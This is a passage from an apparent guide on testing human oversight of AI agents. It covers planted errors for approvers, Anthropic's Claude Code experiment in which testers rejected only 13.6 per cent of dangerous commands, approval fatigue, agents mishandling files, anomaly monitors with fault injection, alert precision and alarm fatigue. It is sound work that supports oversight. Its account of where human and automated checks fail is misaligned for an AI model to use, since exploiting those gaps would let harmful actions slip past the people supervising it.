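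The engineers also shouldn't know which decisions the testers are scoring. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case, although all had agreed to take part in the study. The hospital revealed an inserted case only when somebody tried to file an abnormal report on it. A company could do the same by telling its engineers that audits take place and making planted proposals look like any others. When an engineer rejects a planted proposal, the company would have to tell her it was planted, or she might waste time investigating a fault that doesn't exist.

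Such feedback can itself change the result. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran an experiment on a platform where people label pictures of blood cells, 20 per cent of them cancerous. Participants also got feedback on other pictures mixed in with these. They missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the rest of the work when half of the feedback pictures showed cancerous cells than when 20 per cent did. Frequent planted errors could therefore be good training for approvers, but a catch rate measured during the training may not last once it stops. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a similar effect from advance warnings, which made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias in an experiment with 175 students who played the part of clinicians.

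A full test also compares the person alone, the system alone and the two together on the same tasks. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) did this with 50 American doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could use a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, those with only conventional resources scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 16 points more than the conventional group. Without the model-alone result, the trial would have suggested that the model had little to offer, rather than that the doctors were failing to benefit from it.

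For the server agent, one group of engineers could solve a task such as "this disk is 95 per cent full" without help. The agent could handle the same task alone on a copy of the servers, and a second group of engineers could review its proposals. Experts would decide beforehand which solutions are harmful.

### Enough people and enough proposals

If 20 engineers all reject a planted command to erase a disk, they might be excellent at catching errors, or the command might be too obvious to miss. To distinguish these explanations, testers need a sample of proposals as well as a sample of people.

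*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that the measured catch rate can depend heavily on which errors a test includes. In one part of the experiment, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6 per cent of these and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions that the task required. They blocked an unrequested phone call to the airport 12 per cent of the time and a public post announcing that the user was travelling 79 per cent of the time. A test with either of these actions as its only planted error would have given a misleading catch rate.

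Radiologists handle this with a *multi-reader, multi-case* study, where the readers are doctors and the cases are patients' images. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the usual design. The readers are typical of the doctors who would do the work, and they don't know who is ill or how common the disease is in the sample. Every reader interprets every case in a fully crossed study, while each group of readers interprets its own batch in a split-plot study. The same readers often interpret the same cases with and without the new technology, in random order and at least a month apart, so that they have time to forget the images.

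The analysis then has to allow for two sources of luck. With *P* people and *Q* proposals, fully crossed, the variance of the average catch rate is roughly:

σ²(people)/*P* + σ²(proposals)/*Q* + σ²(rest)/(*P* × *Q*)

Testers can shrink the first term only by recruiting more people, and the second only by writing more planted errors. If twelve engineers each judge the same 20 planted errors and reject half of them, treating these as 240 independent decisions gives a 95 per cent margin of about 6 points either way. But if catch rates vary between engineers with a standard deviation of 15 points, and between proposals with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is close to the spread in Yan's experiment, the margin is about 13 points.

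Published studies can get this wrong too. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung scans, says its confidence intervals are probably too narrow because the studies it pooled didn't report the data needed to account for shared readers and cases.

The people in the sample should vary in experience as the real approvers do. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5 per cent of the mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8 per cent for inexperienced readers. When it was right, both groups scored around 80 per cent. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and the least experienced doctors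 were the most likely both to follow wrong advice about ear infections and to disregard right advice. A company whose junior staff approve proposals at night would therefore need separate values of both *c* and *f* for them.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before most actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) explains why the company replaced most of these requests with an automated check, and reports a test of how well people had been reviewing them.

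Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor to work in a specially built environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 per cent.

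Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the check had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, perhaps because some commands were hard for both to recognise. If their successes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than the check alone.

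Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*, "where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". It is related to the loss of attention in people who monitor a system for a long time, but an approver has to keep responding because the work stops until she answers. Part of the drop could also come from careless testers being overrepresented among the late results, since people who click through requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, unless the vendor chose the moment of the dangerous command at random.

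The comparison between people and the automated check has a serious gap because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either of them refused in the experiment. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. One customer, Gusto, found that the check refused something in about 10 per cent of sessions, but that figure doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it tested, which limits how far the result applies to others. The company had an interest in the outcome, since it was using the result to defend a change to its own product.

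### Does the result apply to people's own work?

The testers had no project of their own that a dangerous command could harm, and they may have wanted to finish and get paid. They also didn't know the code, so they had less reason to notice that a command was out of place. An engineer looking after servers she built might catch far more than 13.6 per cent. The experiment is better evidence that a permission request doesn't guarantee that people will read a command carefully, even when it is plainly dangerous and they know somebody is evaluating them.

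Anthropic's usage data come from people's real projects, but they don't include a catch rate. Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests in Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex, but an approval rate reveals little unless we know how many proposals deserved rejection. A perfect approver of the server agent's proposals, for example, would approve 99.9 per cent of them. Plans offer a more informative comparison, because users reject 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. Users are evidently willing to refuse the agent when they have something substantial to judge, although plans may also be wrong more often, or give people more to have preferences about.

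Other evidence suggests that real approvers skim. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 per cent. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70 against 43 per cent). Those working on safety-critical systems also reported doing so more often for six of the seven types of action, so having more at stake doesn't seem to be enough to make people read closely. One plausible reason, given in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, is that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep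 moving rather than from growing trust.

Some users remove the approval step. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval. Testers should therefore check how many actions reach the approver. If a quarter of the server agent's harmful proposals bypassed the approver and she caught 80 per cent of the rest, she would stop only 60 per cent overall.

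### What a catch rate of 13.6 per cent would mean

If the server company's engineer caught 13.6 per cent of harmful proposals, about 8.6 of the 10 each month would go through. At the 5 per cent rate seen after 50 requests, 9.5 would go through. She would reach her fiftieth proposal after about 48 minutes, so the lower rate would apply for most of her day. Even at the 13.6 per cent rate, if she also refused 3 per cent of harmless proposals, a harmful action would have to do about 220 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal for the approval step to be worthwhile.

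The precision of these numbers depends on how many people were tested. The usual 95 per cent margin for a catch rate *c* measured on *n* people, with one planted error each, is 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*). For 13.6 per cent and 1,053 people it is about 2 points, so between 8.4 and 8.8 of the 10 harmful actions would go through. With 30 people it is about 12 points, and the range is 7.4 to 9.9. A test of 30 people could hardly distinguish approvers who catch a quarter of all errors from approvers who catch almost none. The formula is also unreliable when only about four people catch the error. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, puts the catch rate between 5 and 30 per cent if four people in 30 catch the error. To get within 5 points, the company would need about 180 people with one planted error each. These margins account for chance in who took part, but not in which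 errors the testers planted.

If the company added a second approver and either engineer could block a proposal, together they would catch about 25 per cent of errors, assuming each caught 13.6 per cent independently. They would also refuse nearly 6 per cent of harmless proposals, or about 590 a month, and take twice as long. Assuming independence is optimistic, because both would probably miss the same well-disguised errors. A majority vote among three engineers would be worse than a single approver, because at least two would have to spot the error, and the catch rate would fall to 5 per cent. Epping and colleagues found this effect in earlier data on blood cells. When only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones, and majority votes missed more as the number of voters rose from one to seven.

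Asking for approval less often should reduce fatigue, but it may not make people more careful. In another part of Yan's experiment, participants set rules in advance for which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18. They approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked about every action. The groups didn't see quite the same requests, because the first group's rules had filtered some out.

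A company could also require approval only for proposals the agent is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a similar arrangement with 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers made people more accurate on the questions the model got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it got wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include many of the server agent's proposals. A company that follows this advice should plant its errors among those high-stakes requests, at the rate its engineers will see them, because a catch rate measured on routine restarts may not hold for high-stakes changes.

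## Human on the loop: testing anomaly detection and alerts

Unlike an approver, who sees every proposal, a supervisor sees only what she checks and what alerts bring to her attention. If the server agent acts without approval, the engineer on duty probably has other work and only glances at the dashboard now and then. The alerts are therefore part of the *safety case*, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for its stated use. According to the Department of Defense, one feature of a trustworthy system is the ability to report problems it can't handle.

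An agent that has wrongly classed volume 14 as unused will not report a problem, so the company also needs an independent monitor. The Department of Defense recommends *runtime assurance*, in which a layer of predictable software around the autonomous system monitors its behaviour and can put it into a safe state. It is hard to define the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour and to check it while the system runs. For example, a rule that flags any deletion of a volume without a backup would catch the deletion of volume 14 but miss the deletion of a volume whose backup is corrupt.

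### Defining anomalies and injecting faults

Testers start by writing down what should set off an alert, which is hard because an alert can be correct and still not matter. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 76 per cent of the alarms about a patient's condition were correct, but only 13 per cent required action. On an ordinary ward, the figures were 39 and 1 per cent. Under IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is *actionable* if staff are expected to intervene within a time window that depends on its priority, as *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) explains. The server company needs a similar definition, because an alert such as "The agent deleted an unusually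 large volume" might be correct every week and never need a response.

Testers next use *fault injection*, which means deliberately introducing faults, here into a copy of the servers. The Department of Defense suggests altering sensor readings, inserting software faults, sending invalid inputs, cutting network connections, using up memory and letting two processes change the same thing at once. For the server agent, testers might freeze the inventory so that it shows last month's data, or disconnect the backup service halfway through a job. They should also take the agent outside its operating conditions, for example by starting a migration, and try cases on either side of any limit it uses. An agent that treats volumes as unused after ninety days may act very differently on day 89 and day 91.

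For each fault, the testers record whether an alert came and, if so, how much of the *time budget* the monitor had left. The time budget is the time between the first possible warning and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm. An alert that arrives after the customer records have gone counts as a miss, even though it might help with the investigation.

A small test might give these invented results:

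| Injected fault | Kind known to the developers? | When the alert came | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of a volume with no backup | Yes | At the command | 30 seconds |
| Inventory frozen at last month's data | Yes | After 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Memory full on a database server | Yes | After 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Deletion of a volume with a corrupt backup | No | After the deletion | None |
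| Two maintenance jobs undoing each other's changes | No | Never | None |

The monitor raised alerts for four of the five faults, but only three of the alerts came in time, all for faults the developers had prepared for. The monitor would have had a perfect score if the test had left out the faults in the last two rows.

For this reason, testers should keep some kinds of fault secret from the developers. Hiding individual cases isn't enough, because a monitor built to catch deletions without a backup will probably catch the next one too, whichever volume it involves. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that nobody can test everything, because many AI components behave unpredictably and small changes in their input can change their output. Results on hidden faults are the best available evidence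 about faults that nobody has foreseen, although the testers did have to think of the hidden ones. Testers can use each hidden kind only once, because the developers will prepare for it after they see the results.

Testers should break the monitor as well, because a monitor that has failed may send no alerts, just like one that has found no problems. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe a heart monitor that stops looking for dangerous rhythms if its signal stays noisy for too long, and makes a continuous foghorn sound when this happens. The server monitor needs an equivalent warning for when its own disk fills up.

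Finally, testers run the monitor on ordinary work to count its false alarms. This part is easy because the company can replay a month of logged actions, though somebody has to investigate each alert in case it is one of the month's 10 harmful actions. Testers should use the settings that staff actually use. In the hospital that Drew and colleagues studied, heart monitors had a mode for patients with pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of those patients. Without it, the monitors could flag normal pacing as a disturbance.

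### The threshold trade-off

Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Harmful actions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. A lower threshold therefore catches more harmful actions and also flags more harmless ones.

*Signal detection theory*, which engineers first developed for radar, describes this trade-off. Let *d* again be the share of harmful actions that set off an alert (the hits), and let *a* be the *false alarm rate*, the share of normal cases that do. If the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is:

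sensitivity = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*a*)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Moving the threshold changes *d* and *a* together but does not change the sensitivity, which only a better monitor or better data for it can raise.

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment with two versions of an automatic mine detector that had the same sensitivity. Half of the 100 trials with each version contained a mine. One version missed 11 of the 50 mines and gave 6 false alarms, while the other missed 5 and gave 12. Both were right in 83 of the 100 trials, so their accuracy wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Testers should report *d* and *a* at several thresholds, usually as a graph called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

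It may be worth accepting extra false alarms to avoid misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that an alerting system with four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task, and that systems prone to misses appear to hurt performance. But a monitor for rare events can easily produce a hundred false alarms for every miss, and the experiment provides little evidence about a ratio that high.

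Timing involves a similar trade-off. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026) points out that an early alert is more likely to be false because the threat may go away by itself. The server monitor could warn the engineer as soon as the agent lists volume 14 as a candidate for deletion, but the agent may list hundreds of volumes that it never deletes.

Delaying alerts can reduce their number. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborn babies, 87 per cent of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented most of these alarms. However, the same delay would use up all the time available to stop the deletion in the first row of the table above.

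### Why rare problems make most alerts false

Suppose the server monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful actions and has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The detection rate is plausible, because automated monitors of AI agents have caught about nine in ten planted violations in recent tests. Each month, the monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The engineer therefore gets about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real.

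The share of alerts that point to a real problem is the *alert precision*. If *b* is the base rate, then:

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *a*)

For the server monitor this is about 8 per cent. On a test set in which half the actions are harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of about 99 per cent. Both figures are correct, so anyone who reads "99 per cent of alerts were real" in a test report needs to know what proportion of the test cases were harmful.

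| Monitor and setting | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms, one month of real use | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Same monitor, 10,000 test cases, half harmful | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms, one month of real use | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| First monitor with a higher threshold, one month of real use | 7 | 10 | 41% |

Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent raises precision to about 47 per cent, but this requires a more sensitive monitor. If the company only raised its current monitor's threshold, the equation for sensitivity implies that the detection rate would fall to about 70 per cent, and the monitor would miss 3 harmful actions a month instead of 1.

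A small test can't reliably distinguish a false alarm rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. In a trial with 100 harmless actions, the worse monitor has a 37 per cent chance of giving no false alarms, and the better one has a 90 per cent chance. Over a month with 10,000 harmless actions, they would give about 100 and 10 false alarms respectively.

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) varied the base rate of threats in an experiment where an automated aid warned people about threats in pictures. The aid always detected 80 per cent of threats and gave false alarms on 40 per cent of pictures without one. Its precision was 18 per cent when 10 per cent of the trials contained a threat and 67 per cent when half of them did. Schuler also cites a study in which 48 doctors tried to work out this kind of figure. They succeeded in 10 per cent of cases when given probabilities and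 in 46 per cent when given counts of people. A test report should probably include counts, such as "9 of 109 alerts were real", as well as percentages.

Alerts with a precision of 8 per cent may still be worth checking. Under a rule that Schuler takes from work by Yang, an alert is worth checking if its precision is greater than the cost of a check divided by what the company gains from catching a real problem. The rule assumes that a check always reveals whether an alert is real. With 9 real alerts in 109, checking is worthwhile if preventing a harm is worth more than about 12 checks. If a check takes ten minutes, that is two hours of an engineer's time, and losing a customer database would cost far more.

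The same reasoning is a case against raising the threshold. Raising it would save about 92 checks a month but let through 2 more harmful actions, so it is worthwhile only if preventing a harmful action is worth less than about 45 checks, or roughly a day's work. The company should therefore keep the lower threshold and have its engineer check every alert, assuming she checks the hundredth as carefully as the first.

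### What false alarms do to people

Hospitals have the most experience with excessive and false alarms. Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 adults in five intensive care units over 31 days. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms that signalled one of six arrhythmias and judged 88.8 per cent of them false.

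Hospital studies often call that figure the false alarm rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false, so precision was about 11 per cent. In signal detection theory, the false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that set off an alarm, and Drew and colleagues did not count normal cases. They also examined only moments when an alarm had gone off, so their study can't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

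One patient produced 45 per cent of the examined alarms. The electrical signal from this patient's heart was weak in six of the seven available recordings, but strong enough to use in the seventh. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the others were too, so the main finding doesn't depend on a single case. It is still useful to know when one source produces many of the alarms. If most of the server monitor's false alarms come from one badly labelled backup job, correcting the label would help more than changing the threshold for everything.

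*Alarm fatigue*, the supervisor's counterpart to approval fatigue, is the loss of responsiveness that comes from too many alarms, especially false or unimportant ones. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related injuries to patients between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died, according to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025). *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a review, reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms. Newer equipment hasn't solved the problem. A 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies and positive effects in 14.

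To look for alarm fatigue, Bonafide and colleagues measured how long nurses took to reach a patient after a potentially critical alarm. In intensive care, the median was 1.6 minutes when the same patient had set off fewer than 30 unimportant alarms in the previous two hours, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16.0 minutes after 80 or more. The last figure is based on only 27 alarms. On the ward, the medians showed no steady trend, but the time within which nurses had answered 90 per cent of alarms rose from 25 to 64 minutes.

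Patients who set off many alarms may also need more care, which may have kept their nurses busy, and the study was too small to adjust for workload. Responding slowly may also have been partly sensible, because a nurse who has learned that a patient's alarms are nearly always false has good reason to finish another task first. But the nurse then responds just as slowly to the rare real alarm.

The effect is stronger for some alarms than for others. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds, and every extra 128 alarms an hour added one second. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and about five extra alarms an hour added a second. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the most urgent alarms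 by letting others wait, which is possible only if the system ranks its alarms well. However, the researchers couldn't tell how many alarms were false, and pressing a button to confirm an alarm doesn't prove that somebody has assessed the patient.

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from that of a heavy workload. Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with help from an imperfect automated aid. For each percentage point increase in the alarms' precision, people acted on them without checking about 0.74 percentage points more often. They checked less often as precision rose, and the two trends crossed at about 70 per cent. In an earlier review, Wickens and Dixon also estimated that an aid must be correct about 70 per cent of the time for its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks.

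Treating 70 per cent as a pass mark would be a mistake, because Schuler's figures on checking alarms came from only three articles and a recent driving experiment found no benefit at 80 per cent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed drivers short dashcam videos, some with warning beeps. When every video contained a hazard, the beeps helped. Drivers located the hazard 77 milliseconds after it began to develop if the beeps came half a second early, compared with 289 milliseconds if the beeps came as it began. When Song and Wolfe made half of the videos safe and added false alarms, warnings no longer made drivers faster or more accurate at detecting hazards, even in the group for whom 80 per cent of the warnings were right.

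The task was easy, with accuracy around 93 per cent, so the warnings could improve it only slightly. In some earlier simulator studies, drivers did benefit from warnings with many errors. Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may partly explain the disagreement, since several earlier studies had eight or fewer per session and theirs had at least 20. If so, a short trial could make a monitor look better than it will after a month of use.

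The server engineer would get about 109 alerts a month, or fewer than four a day, so she wouldn't face as many alarms as intensive care staff do. But she would see about eleven false alerts for every real one, and might go more than a week without a real one. The hospital studies can't show how people behave when alerts are few but mostly false, because the staff in those studies had many alarms. The company would have to test this by planting faults over several weeks.

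Training may help a little. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), nurses who used a reminder tool responded to alarms 15 to 23 per cent faster. A ten-minute response would then take about eight minutes, and most of the alarms nurses answered would still be unimportant.

### What alarm standards require

IEC 60601-1-8 requires each medical alarm to have a priority based on how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. Testers check that the priorities are right, that people can hear or see each alarm from where they normally work, and that they can tell urgent alarms from the rest. In the study by Drew and colleagues, the monitors gave three repeated beeps for a crisis, two beeps for a warning, one for an advisory and a silent message for anything less.

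That study also shows how setting an alarm's priority too high adds needless noise. The manufacturer had set one rhythm disturbance to produce a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to a two-beep warning. The warning sounded 4,361 times in the month. About 95 per cent of these alarms were false, and guidelines recommend no treatment for the disturbance even when it is real.

Just as an alarm must be audible, an alert from the server monitor must reach somebody who will deal with it, which an email at three in the morning probably won't. Testers should also check that somebody is responsible for each alert. The Swedish departments had nobody assigned to the central alarm screens, and one doctor told the researchers that beeping can go on because everyone thinks it is somebody else's problem.

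Chemical plants and refineries use the standard ISA-18.2 and the industry guideline EEMUA 191, which set limits on the number of alarms. About six an hour per operator is acceptable, and about twelve is the most that one person can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an *alarm flood*, and floods should take up less than 1 per cent of the time. About 80 per cent of alarms should have low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. These limits weren't written for hospitals, but for comparison, the two busier Swedish departments had 17 and 18 alarms per nurse per hour.

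The server monitor averages far fewer alerts per hour than the limit, but it could still raise too many at once. If a network switch fails and forty servers become unreachable, the monitor may raise forty alerts in a minute. Testers should cause such a failure on purpose and plant one harmful deletion during it. They can then check whether the monitor groups the forty alerts into one, and whether the deletion alert appears at the top of the engineer's alert list or on the third page.

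## Human on the loop: testing the supervisor's response

An alert prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. The engineer on duty has to notice it, understand what the server agent is doing, decide whether to interfere, and then do so. All of this has to fit into the time budget, along with two delays that she can't control:

monitor's delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + delay before the command takes effect ≤ time budget

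Suppose the deletion of volume 14 becomes irreversible after 30 seconds. If the monitor raises its alert immediately but a stop command takes 5 seconds to reach the server, the engineer has 25 seconds to send it.

Testers should time the stages separately, because a total of 40 seconds doesn't show what to fix. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments on drivers who take over from an automated car. Researchers in this field record when the driver looks at the road, puts their hands on the wheel, and first brakes or steers. Testers could similarly record when the engineer opens the alert, opens the details of the volume, and presses "stop". Understanding and deciding involve fewer observable actions, so testers may have to freeze a simulation and question her, as in SAGAT.

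The slowest stage of the response may be getting to the controls. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the request to take over. An engineer who gets an alert on her phone at home has to find her laptop and log in, which could easily take longer than the rest of her response.

### The slow tail

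Suppose supervisors respond in a median of 4 seconds and have 8 seconds available. This sounds comfortable, but response times usually have a long tail of slow ones. A common way to model the tail is a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. If the spread (the standard deviation of the natural logarithms) is 0.6, about two-thirds of responses take between 2.2 and 7.3 seconds. The share that miss the limit is:

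1 − Φ(ln(8/4) / 0.6) ≈ 12 per cent

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The average response time is 4.8 seconds, so a test report that gave only the average would suggest there was plenty of time.

| Median | Spread | Average | Responses that miss 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.6 | 4.8 s | 12% |
| 3 s | 0.6 | 3.6 s | 5% |
| 4 s | 0.3 | 4.2 s | 1% |
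| 5 s | 0.3 | 5.2 s | 6% |

The supervisors in the last row are slower on average than those in the first, but they miss the limit half as often because they are more consistent. For a given spread, the miss rate depends only on the ratio of the limit to the median response time. An engineer with 25 seconds to stop a deletion and a median response time of 12.5 seconds would also be late 12 per cent of the time.

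The spread of 0.6 is illustrative, but it is close to what driving experiments suggest. Zhang and colleagues estimated from 14 studies reporting both figures that the mean takeover time is about 1.12 times the median. If individual times were lognormal, that ratio would imply a spread of about 0.48, and 7 or 8 per cent of responses would miss the limit. But people in an experiment are awake and at the controls. Zhang and colleagues note that crash risk depends on outliers, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, rather than on the average. A supervisor who never responds has no response time, so testers have to count her as a failure rather than leave her out of the data.

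### Why monitoring makes people slower and less reliable

In 1943, the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the operators' working conditions and reproduced them in a laboratory. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank circle in equal steps, once a second, and reported the rare times it skipped one. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes.

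Participants missed many more skips after the first half hour, and performance stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it completely, and a telephone call urging them to try harder did the same for a while. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement, because telling other participants to be on high alert at a particular time had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) adds that feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline. In later experiments it describes, the responses people did make became slower as the watch went on, and 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the problem.

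Psychologists still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, become less willing to report doubtful ones, or simply stop looking. Klein and Feltmate point out that someone who stops looking makes fewer correct reports and fewer false ones, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two causes. Testers should therefore record where supervisors look as well as what they report, because a sound might help an engineer who isn't looking at the dashboard, but a clearer dashboard won't.

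The server engineer has an alarm, which Mackworth's participants did not, so his results apply most directly to the harmful actions that her monitor misses. She is unlikely to find these by watching the screen. If the monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful actions, it misses about one a month.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for much longer than half an hour if it hardly ever changes, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it instead. But then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

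Bainbridge also argued that an operator who notices a problem and has to take over suddenly must act on minimal information. People who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who takes over suddenly has had no such preparation. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. The server agent could do this if it kept clearing disk space while a faulty program filled the disk again, and the engineer might hear about the problem only when there was nothing left to clear. Bainbridge thought failures that take only seconds needed an automatic response.

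Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Their participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules, and then had to decide without it when it failed. Those who knew less about the current situation took longer to decide after the failure. This loss of awareness depended considerably on how much control people had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. They called the result the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*, although it affects people on the loop.

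People monitor automation less well when they have other work. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people with other tasks to do detected far fewer automation failures after about 20 minutes if the automation's reliability had been constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases. A test in which the engineer only watches the agent could therefore give an excellent result that is a poor guide to how well she monitors it on an ordinary day.

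### How long drivers take to respond

The largest body of measurements comes from driving simulators. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of this variation reflects how much time drivers had. In one experiment, people who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, which gave a 60-second countdown, drivers took nearly 20 seconds. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take over, so a driver who responds slowly may have been able to respond faster. For the same reason, a company can't use its engineers' response times under a two-minute limit to predict how they would do under a 30-second one.

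Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Sound instead of only a visual request | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
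| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |

The results for closed eyes, sound and anticipation come from five or fewer studies each. Across all the experiments, conditions with slower average response times also tended to have a wider spread (the correlation was 0.82), so anything that slows the typical driver probably makes very late responses more common.

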